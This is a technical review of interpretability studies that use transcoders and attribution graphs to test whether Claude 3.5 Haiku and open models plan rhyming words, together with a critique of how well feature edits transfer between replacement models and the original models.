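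Both scores measure the errors at their stored values, so they can't be used to tell how those errors would respond to an edit. They also use absolute values, so two strong edges with opposite signs count as a lot of influence even if they cancel out. Still, a low score is a useful warning that much of the computation on a prompt has no traceable cause.

Researchers read pruned versions of these graphs, and pruning lowers the scores further if the removed nodes count as errors. For an acronym prompt, the default pruning left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. Lighter pruning left 236 nodes, with a score of 0.87.

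### Ablating every feature

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predicted the effects of edits on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph by setting its activation to zero, and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. For a feature that reads at layer $i$, they used constrained patching over layers $i$ to $i+2$, a range they call arbitrary. They expressed each change as a fraction of the later feature's original activation and compared it with the pair's influence in the graph. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.72.

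The ablation results are better evidence of transfer than any of the scores above. The ablations covered every feature in the graph instead of a few promising ones, and they set features to zero instead of to a large negative multiple. In the example plots, few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect under ablation, or the reverse.

However, a ranking doesn't reflect the sizes of effects. Predicted effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would have a perfect rank correlation with measured effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The comparison also leaves out signs, since influence is always positive and the researchers took the absolute value of each measured change. An ablation that raised a feature's activation when the graph implied a fall would still count as agreement. Constrained patching also nearly guarantees the direct effects, so some of the agreement was inevitable.

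The original model's output is harder to predict by construction. In a related test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured the change in the output distribution by its KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A feature's total influence on the output predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. The multi-step paths in the graphs therefore contain some information about the original model. But KL divergence measures only how much the distribution changes, not which words become more or less likely, so a feature's influence could predict the size of the change even if the feature promoted the wrong rhyme.

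### The same perturbation in both models

For a more complete test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen in both. They used three types of perturbation:

- **Encoder vectors.** They added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. These are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.
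- **Random directions.** They added a random vector to the stream. Much of such a vector may fall in dimensions that the model hardly uses.
- **Upstream features.** They perturbed a feature at an earlier layer. They think this comes closest to the states that ordinary text produces, and it also most resembles the edits in planning experiments.

At each later layer they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones, which gives the change $d_o$ in the original model and the change $d_l$ in the local replacement model. They compared the two by cosine similarity and normalised squared error. Taking the original model's change as the yardstick, these are

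$$\cos = \frac{d_o \cdot d_l}{\lVert d_o\rVert\,\lVert d_l\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\lVert d_l - d_o\rVert^2}{\lVert d_o\rVert^2}$$

One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The cosine similarity varied between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 depending on the layer perturbed. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The predicted direction of the change got gradually worse, and the error in its size could become what the paper calls catastrophic. Larger dictionaries didn't fix this. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest ones it then grew slightly faster than with cross-layer transcoders.

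Cosine similarity ignores size, whereas squared error penalises mistakes in both size and direction. If $r$ is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one, then

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos$$

With the cosine held at 0.8, the error depends on $r$ as follows:

| Predicted size relative to true size | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no change predicted) | 1.0 |
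| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 18 |

The figures for one layer later are consistent with a prediction that is the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the true change. By this measure, a prediction twice as large as the true change does worse than predicting that the edit has no effect.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the mismatch, which would explain why the predicted size of an effect is so much less accurate than its direction. A wrong denominator changes the length of the vector that the next layer reads but not its direction, and this error can compound from layer to layer. If each layer overstated the effect by 10%, the predicted effect after ten layers would be 2.6 times its true size, and the squared error would be about 3.6 even if the cosine stayed at 0.8.

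### What this implies for a planned word

These tests used general prompts, not poems. A word planned at the line break has to act through the remaining layers there, reach later positions through attention, and pass through more layers before it changes the end of the line. Measured agreement is weakest for effects that travel that far. The tests also perturbed a fixed prompt at one position, so they are even less like experiments in which the model writes a new line. The results also don't carry over directly to Haiku. Its cross-layer transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error of the 18-layer model's, which is a reason to expect worse agreement, though reconstruction error and agreement are only loosely related.

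Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay with depth seems at odds with the success of their case studies, including the edits to planned words. The case studies probably succeed partly because they require much less agreement between the models. The researchers edit a whole group of features at once, use whichever layer range has the largest effect, and check only whether the output moves in the expected direction. To turn "rabbit" into "green", an edit only has to change the parts of the residual stream that determine the scores of those two words. The rest of the stream can differ from the prediction, and a strong edit can compensate for an effect that is weaker than expected.

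A graph can therefore be a good guide to which features to edit even when it predicts the size of the effect poorly. The decay with depth gives little reason to expect it to predict how the probability of "green" varies with steering strength.

### Transcoders for open models

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, tested the per-layer transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen released for Qwen-3. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 97.3 to 98.7% of prompts, with an average KL divergence below 0.003. These results aren't comparable with the 50% for the 18-layer model. The prompts ask for an entry in a fixed format, in some cases one of just four commands, so the next token may often be easy to predict. More importantly, Mao and colleagues don't specify whether the replacement model in this test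 included stored errors, as the ones they use to trace circuits do. If it did, and attention was frozen too, its output would automatically match the original model's.

The steering results are a better indication of how these models respond to edits. These experiments multiplied the activations of features involved in extracting and recalling facts, and measured how many facts the whole system retained. The 4-billion-parameter model retained 84% unedited, 22% with the features at five times their normal activation, and 87% at ten times. This pattern would be hard to predict from a graph in which effects grow in proportion to the edit, and the model's 97.3% agreement on unedited prompts did not indicate it.

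A test on an image generator definitely left out the error terms. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 MLPs of FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders and generating images for 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same as the original model's but not identical. Like the token-matching tests, this shows that the reconstructions are good enough for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't show what would happen after an edit.

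A transcoder's Jacobian, the table of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is more informative about small edits. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobian of an open per-layer transcoder with that of the true MLP at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the two, each flattened into a vector, was only about 0.3. Nearly all the agreement came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron of the MLP. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

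Olah argued that a readable transcoder should probably omit some weak slopes that superposition creates, so a perfect score isn't the goal. Omitting a few weak slopes would not lower the cosine to 0.3, though. If there were one strong slope of 1 and nine weak ones of 0.2, a transcoder that captured only the strong one would score 0.86. A real MLP has thousands of directions, so its weak slopes could add up to much more. The transcoder may also do better along the directions that planning uses, since the Jacobian comparison gives no special weight to directions that occur in ordinary text. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

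They also took a preliminary look at two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature used its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They see this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original model. That inference isn't very secure, because a CLT feature that correctly summarised a chain of neurons in several layers would also not match any one of them.

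Decoder directions also matter because they determine what an edit adds to the original model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a transcoder in a controlled setting where the true vectors that an MLP writes are known. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with a normalised squared error of only 0.01, but its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.709 with the true vectors, an angle of about 45 degrees. Editing a feature with that cosine would add a vector with only about half of its squared length along the true direction.

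### Training transcoders to match responses

If transcoders don't respond to edits as the original model does, one could train them to. Olah's Jacobian loss does this directly, but the evidence for it comes from a toy problem.

In a replication of circuit tracing by several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried training transcoders to better match the output of a real language model, GPT-2. They started with per-layer transcoders that had an additional linear path from input to output. They put all the transcoders into the model at once, without error terms, and trained them to reduce both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the original model's output. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the share of unexplained variance hardly changed (from 0.226 to 0.23). But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, and they didn't pursue the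 method. They suggest that a greater weight on reconstruction might have helped. The loss compared the two models only on unedited text, so it didn't directly train the transcoders to respond correctly to edits.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch between reconstruction error and output when they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a single linear map to correct the result. This model had a much higher reconstruction error than one built from transcoders, but its output was closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn in order to lower reconstruction error apparently makes little difference to the model's behaviour.

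Shabalin and Piotrowski propose initializing a transcoder's encoder vectors from the original model. Instead of starting with random directions, they used the directions that the MLP's neurons respond to, with a little noise, and then trained as usual. In a transcoder with about 256,000 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder vector had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster. Features that stay close to real neurons are at least tied to something in the original model, which a low reconstruction error does not ensure. However, they may inherit the neurons' polysemanticity, which transcoders were meant to avoid. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare the two models' responses to edits with and without this initialization, so it isn't known whether it improves transfer.

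## Editing planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the poem study, Lindsey and colleagues used the cross-layer transcoder to choose which features to edit, then made the edits in Haiku itself by constrained patching and measured Haiku's output. They observed directly that the edits work in the original model, but had to infer that unedited Haiku chooses its rhymes through the steps in the graph.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

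The graph started from the output "rabbit" at the end of the second line and worked backwards. Many of the important features were at the line break before the second line. If Haiku had improvised, they should have been near the end of that line. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". These activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn fed features just before the last word for saying "rabbit". The full graph also contained groups of features that promoted the earlier sounds of possible endings, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

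The candidate features don't seem to be specific to planning. Hanna and Ameisen describe them as simply representing the word. They look like a plan because they are active before the word appears. Lindsey and colleagues also count having two candidates as a sign of planning, since Haiku seems to hold several possible endings at once and then favour one. But a model could also represent some rhymes at the line break, write the line without regard to them, and choose between them at the end.

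Feature labels can mislead here too. One feature in the poem's graph is typically active just before "rabbit" but lowers that word's score and raises the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often found such features in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. Features grouped by when they are active could therefore partly counteract each other. However, the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any edits, so they couldn't regroup features to improve the results.

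### One effective position

In the simplest experiments, Lindsey and colleagues kept the text the same up to the last word and changed only the features at the line break. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyming sound, or injected different ones, and found that these edits strongly affected the probabilities of possible last words.

They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, trying this edit at each token position in turn. They had found the "green" feature in another poem, and it responded to the word "green" in many contexts, even when misspelled. The edit had an effect only at the line break, six words before the word it changed.

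*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) splits this result into three claims: the edit works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the line break holds a representation of the planned word. Separating them is useful because a single effective position just before the last word would be compatible with improvisation, since an edit there can directly influence the output. In Haiku, the edit had no effect at that position, although it should have worked best there if the "green" feature simply raised the score of "green" wherever it was active.

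The sweep is harder to interpret than it looks, though. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. If the researchers suppressed them by multiplying their activations, this would have done nothing at other positions, where the edit could only add "green" and leave the plan for "rabbit" intact. Frozen attention also affects the results. If the heads involved in choosing the last word take 40% of their information from the line break and 1% from "carrot", for example, any edit at "carrot" would have a fortieth of the effect it would have at the line break through those heads. The sweep therefore partly measures which positions the heads read from. That is still informative about Haiku, but the sweep covers only one poem.

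Keeping the text fixed also meant testing "green" after "His hunger was like a starving", where it makes little sense. Any increase in its probability came from an edit strong enough to work against the context.

### Changing the words before the rhyme

To find out whether the planned word affects the words leading up to it, Lindsey and colleagues traced another graph from the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features were active at the line break and promoted features that typically precede comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

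They then repeated the earlier edits but let Haiku write the whole second line. As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the results, suppressing "rabbit" produced a sensible line ending in "habit", and injecting "green" produced a sensible but unrhymed line ending in "green". Each experiment used 500 samples, so sampling error is at most about 4 percentage points, and chance can't plausibly explain a large shift in the endings.

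The switch to "habit" is limited evidence of planning. Few words rhyme with "grab it", so a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would probably also produce "habit" if it couldn't produce "rabbit". The stronger evidence is that an edit made before the line began changed the words leading up to the rhyme. If Haiku chose the rhyme only at the end of the line, and the line break had no influence on that choice, the edit should not have changed the middle of the line.

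### Injecting words into 25 poems

The carrot couplet was a chosen example, so Lindsey and colleagues also took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into them. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in each poem, that is 35 of 50. They published four of the poems as examples of success:

| First line | Unedited second line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
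|---|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the peaceful night | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
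| There once was a bot named Claude, | Whose responses were never flawed | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

One of the successes ends in "hare". Either the researchers counted endings by meaning, which would make the standard behind the 70% slightly looser than described, or they included this line by mistake. The "hare" ending also suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the exact word.

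None of the eight edited lines rhymes with its first line. The injected word overrode the rhyme, one of the two requirements the planned word is supposed to satisfy. Haiku fit the rest of the line to the new word, but much more closely in some lines than in others. "Upon the meadow's verdant green" departs from the unedited line at the first word and sets a scene in which "green" belongs. In "Helpful and green", the word fits only grammatically. Three of the "rabbit" lines end in a "like a" comparison, which can attach a rabbit to almost any subject.

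The injection might also work by changing the topic. A "rabbit" feature at the line break could make words related to rabbits, such as "hop" and "bounce", more likely throughout the line, and "rabbit" itself might then appear somewhere. This would not explain why the word so often comes last, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often it appeared earlier in the line, or how often it appeared in the lines that failed. A test that Hanna and Ameisen later devised for Qwen-3 would help. They removed the last word from both the original line and the edited one, then checked which better led the steered model to the new rhyme. If Haiku writes the edited line to lead up to "green", that line should make "green" easier to predict than the original line does.

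Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often the poems end in "rabbit" or "green" without the edit. The omission matters little, because the rate is presumably close to zero: poems about moonlight or books seldom end in "rabbit". A comparison with other injected features would have been more useful, because it would show whether Haiku uses the line break specifically to choose an ending or whether almost any strong signal there affects the next line. Haiku seems to store other information at such tokens too. In the same paper, features for harmful requests were often active at the line breaks after a user's message.

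### Poems without planned-word features

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan.

The missing-features explanation is plausible because the transcoder's reconstruction error is large, and it would mean that planning is more common than the graphs suggest. If Haiku instead doesn't always plan, the carrot couplet shows something it can do but often doesn't. Both explanations could be true of different poems, and the feature count alone isn't enough to tell which applies.

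The 25-poem test doesn't settle the question either. Suppose that half of those poems had planned-word features and that injection always worked in them. They would account for only 50 percentage points of the 70% success rate, so injection would have to work in at least 40% of the remaining poems to supply the other 20. Either Haiku had plans in some of these remaining poems that the transcoder missed, or an injected word can determine the ending of a line that Haiku would not otherwise have planned. In the latter case, a successful injection is poor evidence that Haiku was planning before the edit.

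Suppression is more informative on this point than injection because it acts on a feature that Haiku activated itself. If removing "rabbit" from the line break changes the line, the unedited line depended on something in that direction. Injecting "green" shows only that Haiku can use such a signal. But suppression does more than remove a feature if the researchers set it to a negative value, as Ameisen and colleagues often had to do.

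### Measured behaviour and inferred mechanism

The poem results come from two different networks and from both fixed and newly written text:

| Result | Network | Text | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs for "rabbit" and "like" | Local replacement model | Fixed | Frozen |
| Effects on the last word, including the position sweep | Haiku | Fixed | Frozen |
| 500 new lines per edit | Haiku | Newly written | Recomputed for the new tokens |
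| Endings in 25 poems | Haiku | Newly written | Recomputed for the new tokens |

The frozen attention in the fixed-text experiments follows from the general procedure of Ameisen and colleagues. Neither paper describes how the researchers handled attention when Haiku wrote new lines, but they could have frozen at most the patterns within the prompt. Since the edit was at the prompt's last token, the line break, freezing those patterns would affect only how the line break attended to the first line. The new words must have attended to the edited line break freely, so the new lines don't depend on artificially restricting that attention.

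The behavioural evidence for planning is therefore good. An edit at an earlier position changed a word that came much later, and Haiku adapted the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen described the study as the only previous work with causal evidence for planning in language models.

The evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker. According to the graph, the "rabbit" features at the line break activate features for saying "rabbit" near the end of the line, and they lead to "like" through features for comparisons. Changing the line-break features changed both words in Haiku, but it would also have done so if the influence had passed through different intermediate steps. Researchers could test the path to "like" by editing the line-break features while holding the comparison features at their original values. If the comparison features carry the influence, most of the effect on "like" should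 disappear. Lindsey and colleagues don't report such an experiment for the poem.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that the line break matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they edited Haiku's plan without a transcoder. They trained one copy of the language model to describe internal states in words and another to turn descriptions back into states. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description of the state at the line break, reconstructed the state from the edited description and put it into the model at that position. When they did this at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, Haiku consistently produced "mouse".

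This makes it unlikely that the line break's importance is an artefact of the cross-layer transcoder. It doesn't confirm that the transcoder's features are the mechanism, because the replacement changed the whole state at that layer, including anything the features miss. Changing carrots to cheese could also have made "mouse" more likely by changing the poem's subject. The same replacement did not change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model.

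### The comparison that would measure transfer

To test transfer quantitatively, someone would have to make the same edit in the local replacement model and compare its effect with the effect in Haiku. With the text fixed up to "starving", a suitable measure is the change in the logit difference between "habit" and "rabbit", which can be calculated from the probabilities before the edit ($p$) and after it ($p'$):

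$$\Delta = \log\frac{p'(\text{habit})}{p'(\text{rabbit})} - \log\frac{p(\text{habit})}{p(\text{rabbit})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppressing the "rabbit" features in Haiku lowers "rabbit" from 60% to 10% and raises "habit" from 15% to 50%. Then $\Delta$ is about 3.0. If the local replacement model gives 6.0 for the same edit, it predicts the direction of the effect correctly but overestimates its size by a factor of two.

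The local replacement model would need the same layer range and the same clamped MLP outputs as Haiku. The graph contains only features that were active on the prompt, and the "green" feature came from another poem, so the researcher would have to add that feature to the local replacement model and run the model. For newly written lines, the researcher could have the full replacement model write its own under the same edit and compare their endings with Haiku's. But the full replacement model makes errors on ordinary text, so a mismatch would be hard to interpret.

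Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Ameisen and colleagues report any of these comparisons for the poem, and the paper omits some of the information needed to make them. Jacopin points out that it gives no numerical steering strength and reports probabilities under the edit without a baseline. The missing strength is more serious, because the "green" edit may have redirected the line only at an unnatural strength. Outsiders can't check this because Haiku and its transcoder are both proprietary. Jacopin also notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the position sweep from start to finish.

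## Repeating the experiment on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't edit Haiku, but they can try similar edits on models with public weights. So far, such edits have changed rhymes in several open models but haven't revealed a planned word at the line break like the one in Haiku.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders, with 163,840 features for each MLP, so they could add each edit to the true MLP output without constrained patching.

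### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest planning task spans two words. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an accountant", and it can reliably choose "an" only if it already represents the noun. They assembled 458 such descriptions, 105 of which required "an". All five models were usually right when the answer was "a", but the 0.6B and 1.7B models answered "a" every time. Only the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

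In the 14B model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and feed into features for saying "a" or "an". To test such noun features, Hanna and Ameisen selected every feature that was active at "is" and either promoted the expected noun (or its beginning) or had the noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They set these features to zero where a model had answered correctly and to five times their activation where it had answered wrongly.

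Zeroing the noun features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a". Boosting randomly chosen active features didn't help. In the graphs, more of the influence on the output passed through the noun features when the model correctly chose "an" than when it failed. For nouns that take "a", the difference was smaller and went the other way. The graphs and the edits in the original model are therefore consistent about when these features matter, though the study doesn't compare the predicted and measured sizes of the effects.

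Little of this effect comes from the "accountant" features promoting "an" directly. In a control that froze the model's other features, zeroing the "accountant" features did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped.

A smaller experiment in Chinese suggests that an edit can succeed even when the graph lacks an important step. Chinese nouns need measure words, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the model must choose the measure word before it writes the noun. In ten examples, the graphs often contained features for the noun but none for the specific measure word. Replacing one example's noun features with another's still produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time, roughly twice the rate from the direct effect alone. Some later MLPs apparently perform a step that the transcoders miss.

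These tasks involve very little looking ahead, and one could object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the larger models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is less plausible.

### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels were enough. They then built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, tracing back from the rhyming word. In the larger models the graphs usually showed the same circuit. For a couplet whose lines end in "stayed" and "laid", it works as follows:

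1. At the end of the first line, some features represent the sound "-ayed", and others mark the end of a line of verse.
2. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of a planned ending.
3. Shortly before the line ends, features for an approaching line ending become active. They make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, which the end-of-line features help the heads find.
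4. The heads bring the "-ayed" sound forward, and it raises the score of "laid".

An attribution graph can't show why a head attends to a position, so the third step needed separate tests. Hanna and Ameisen ran them on couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so accuracy before the edit was 100%. Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line lowered accuracy to below 20% in every model but the smallest. Suppressing the features for an approaching ending in the second line had a similar effect. Boosting those features early in the line made the rhyme come more than two words too soon, and sometimes the model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

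They also edited attention directly. They found the five heads whose attention to the first line fell most when they suppressed the features for an approaching ending, then redirected that attention to the start of the text. Accuracy again fell well below 100%, though it stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than with the feature edits. This result is especially useful because the edit changes only a few attention weights. The transcoder helped to choose the heads, but the edit did not use its decoder directions.

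In the carrot couplet, the rhyming sound is available to Qwen-3 from the start, but the model seems to choose the word late. Its circuit therefore matches neither of the two obvious strategies.

### Moving a couplet to a different rhyme

The sound features at the end of the first line were the best candidates for a plan, so Hanna and Ameisen tried to replace them. They multiplied the original couplet's sound features by −3 and added those of a randomly chosen couplet at seven times their activation. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given how often they rhyme at all. The edit also changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling would.

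In Haiku, changes in the middle of the line were the best evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen went further and tested whether the changed words helped set up the new rhyme. When the steered model had to supply only the last word, it produced the new rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the steered wording, so the changed words didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original ones.

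When a model was given the steered line with the steering turned off, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This fits the circuit found earlier, because the unedited first line is still in the text and the model can retrieve the original sound from it just before it needs a rhyme.

The comparison of contexts isn't very sensitive, because a rhyme sound usually allows many words and one of them may fit the original line by chance. The results for the 8B and 14B models also slightly favoured planning. But even a perfect success rate for the new rhyme would have been weak evidence of a planned word, because features that only record how the first line ended would have the same effect if the model used them later. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, since an early representation causes a later rhyme. A record of the first line's sound can't explain Haiku's switch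 to "green", however, because "green" didn't rhyme with that line.

Some results did hint at planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a word was active slightly before that word appeared, such as a "night" feature before the phrase "in the night". Boosting such features in simple children's stories sometimes produced phrasing that led up to the word, as in "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, though, only about 10% of the steered texts were coherent, contained the word and had wording adapted to it.

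### Planning and improvising in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Instead of transcoders, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into features and rebuild the same vector. For each word in the line, they found a set of features that alone could recover at least 60% of the model's prediction. They then searched this set for features whose decoder directions promoted a later word.

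Nainani and colleagues suppressed the candidate features in groups and let the model rewrite the line. No group had all the effects that their definition of planning requires. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they appeared alongside features for speech sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". They conclude that the model was improvising.

Their method would probably miss a plan that specified only a sound. A feature for the sound "it" doesn't have to promote "habit" in particular, and a feature that promotes no later word in the line never becomes a candidate. The result is therefore evidence against an early plan for the word "habit", but not against an early representation of the rhyme.

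The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks that it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second items, which the code refers to with "1". A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1".

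If the classification is right, a model with about two billion parameters can prepare for a later token in some settings, even though it improvises the couplet. But the classification is uncertain, because some features counted as planning promoted ten tokens, only one of which seemed related to the task. Suppressing those features may have disrupted something other than a plan.

### The position sweep on small models

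Jacopin repeated the sweep in which an edit to Haiku worked only at the line break, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest Qwen-3 models. The other studies of Qwen-3 and Gemma didn't repeat it. Jacopin's experiments used six open cross-layer transcoders, and the main sweep covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

These models hardly rhyme without an example to follow, so the prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. One ended with "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin went through the token positions one at a time, suppressing features for words such as "about", injecting a feature for "around", and measuring the probability of "around" as the next word. Jacopin repeated this at eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100.

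Each of the seven combinations had a single effective position, which was the last token of the prompt in six of them and the token before it in the seventh. On Gemma, the edit raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 48%. On Llama, a similar edit raised the probability of "that" to 85%. In the five Qwen-3 combinations, the probability of the injected word stayed below 1%, too low to change what the model would normally write.

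Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected word. In all 247 with a detectable effect, the effect peaked at the last token. The largest effect at any line break roughly tripled a tiny probability.

Like the sweep on Haiku, the sweep on these models has a single spike, but in a different place. An edit at the last token can promote a word directly, without any planning. To find out how much of the result came from this direct effect, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with ten random features and ten random directions in each of three combinations.

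For random features too, the increase in the probability of the word each one promoted was usually largest at the last token (10 of 10 draws on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on Qwen-3). The position of the spike is therefore weak evidence of where a model chooses its rhyme. The size of the effect did depend on the feature. No random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.3%, while the chosen features reached 48% on Gemma and 85% on Llama. On Qwen-3, the chosen feature was only about four times as effective as the best random one. Jacopin found no comparable spike when running the procedure on a version of Gemma with random weights.

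### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the line break after the third line, edited the features there and let the model write the entire fourth line. This setup is much closer to the experiment on Haiku. Jacopin tested four combinations of model and transcoder and generated 8,640 lines, some with the features edited and some without.

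On Gemma, with the smaller of its two transcoders, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. It never came first without the edit. On Llama, the injected word "that" came first in 470 of 540 lines. The edit seldom affected the end of the line. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" opens with the injected word but still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

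At first glance, the edit did seem to move a few rhymes on Gemma. The number of lines ending in a word that rhymes with "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But a line that starts with "around" may end in "around" or "found" just by repeating itself. Jacopin counted again under stricter rules:

| Lines counted as reaching the new rhyme | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| All lines ending in the new rhyme | 21 | 38 |
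| Leaving out lines that end in "around" itself | 17 | 23 |
| Leaving out lines with "around" before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| Leaving out every line that contains "around" | 17 | 0 |

The strictest count is too small to support Jacopin's conclusion that the edit removes rhymes the model would otherwise have reached by itself. Only 17 edited lines lack "around". At the unedited rate of 17 in 715, one would expect 0.4 of them to end in the new rhyme, so finding none is unsurprising. The recount does show that the rise from 21 to 38 isn't evidence of planning.

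In the other three combinations, at most 4 lines ended in the new rhyme in any condition. The experiment could have detected a success rate of about 6% on Gemma with the smaller transcoder, and between 1% and 5% in the others. In Haiku, by comparison, 70% of lines ended in the injected word. The Qwen-3 result is weak evidence, though, because the injected word appeared in only 1 of 180 lines, so the edit may have been too weak.

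Gemma's behaviour makes the Haiku result more convincing in one respect, because it shows that a crude intervention at the line break can produce the injected word immediately. In Haiku, "green" came at the end of the line. The choice of words may explain part of the difference, since "around" and "that" can easily start a line of verse, but "rabbit" seldom does.

### Features that were silent where the edit worked

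Two aspects of Jacopin's method limit what it can show about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found their features through an attribution graph. Jacopin had no software for building such graphs from these transcoders on a consumer graphics card, and instead compared every feature's decoder direction with every token in the vocabulary. Jacopin then kept the features that pointed to ordinary English words and grouped them by rhyme using a pronouncing dictionary. This left 287 features on Gemma's smaller transcoder.

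This kind of search finds features that push the model to say a word. It can miss a feature that represents a rabbit and affects the output only through later steps, which is how the planned-word features in Haiku seem to work. To reduce this risk, Jacopin examined all the features active at the line breaks in one prompt per combination. Features pointing to the upcoming rhyme were at most trivially more common there than in the middle of a line. That check also relied on decoder directions, so it could have missed the same features.

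The other limitation is that, in all seven combinations, the features Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the last token, where the edit had its main effect. Setting an inactive feature to −10 adds the feature's decoder direction with the sign reversed and removes nothing from the model. The edit therefore consisted of two additions, one pushing the model away from "about" and the other pushing it towards "around". In Haiku, by contrast, the suppressed "rabbit" features had been active at the line break before they were edited.

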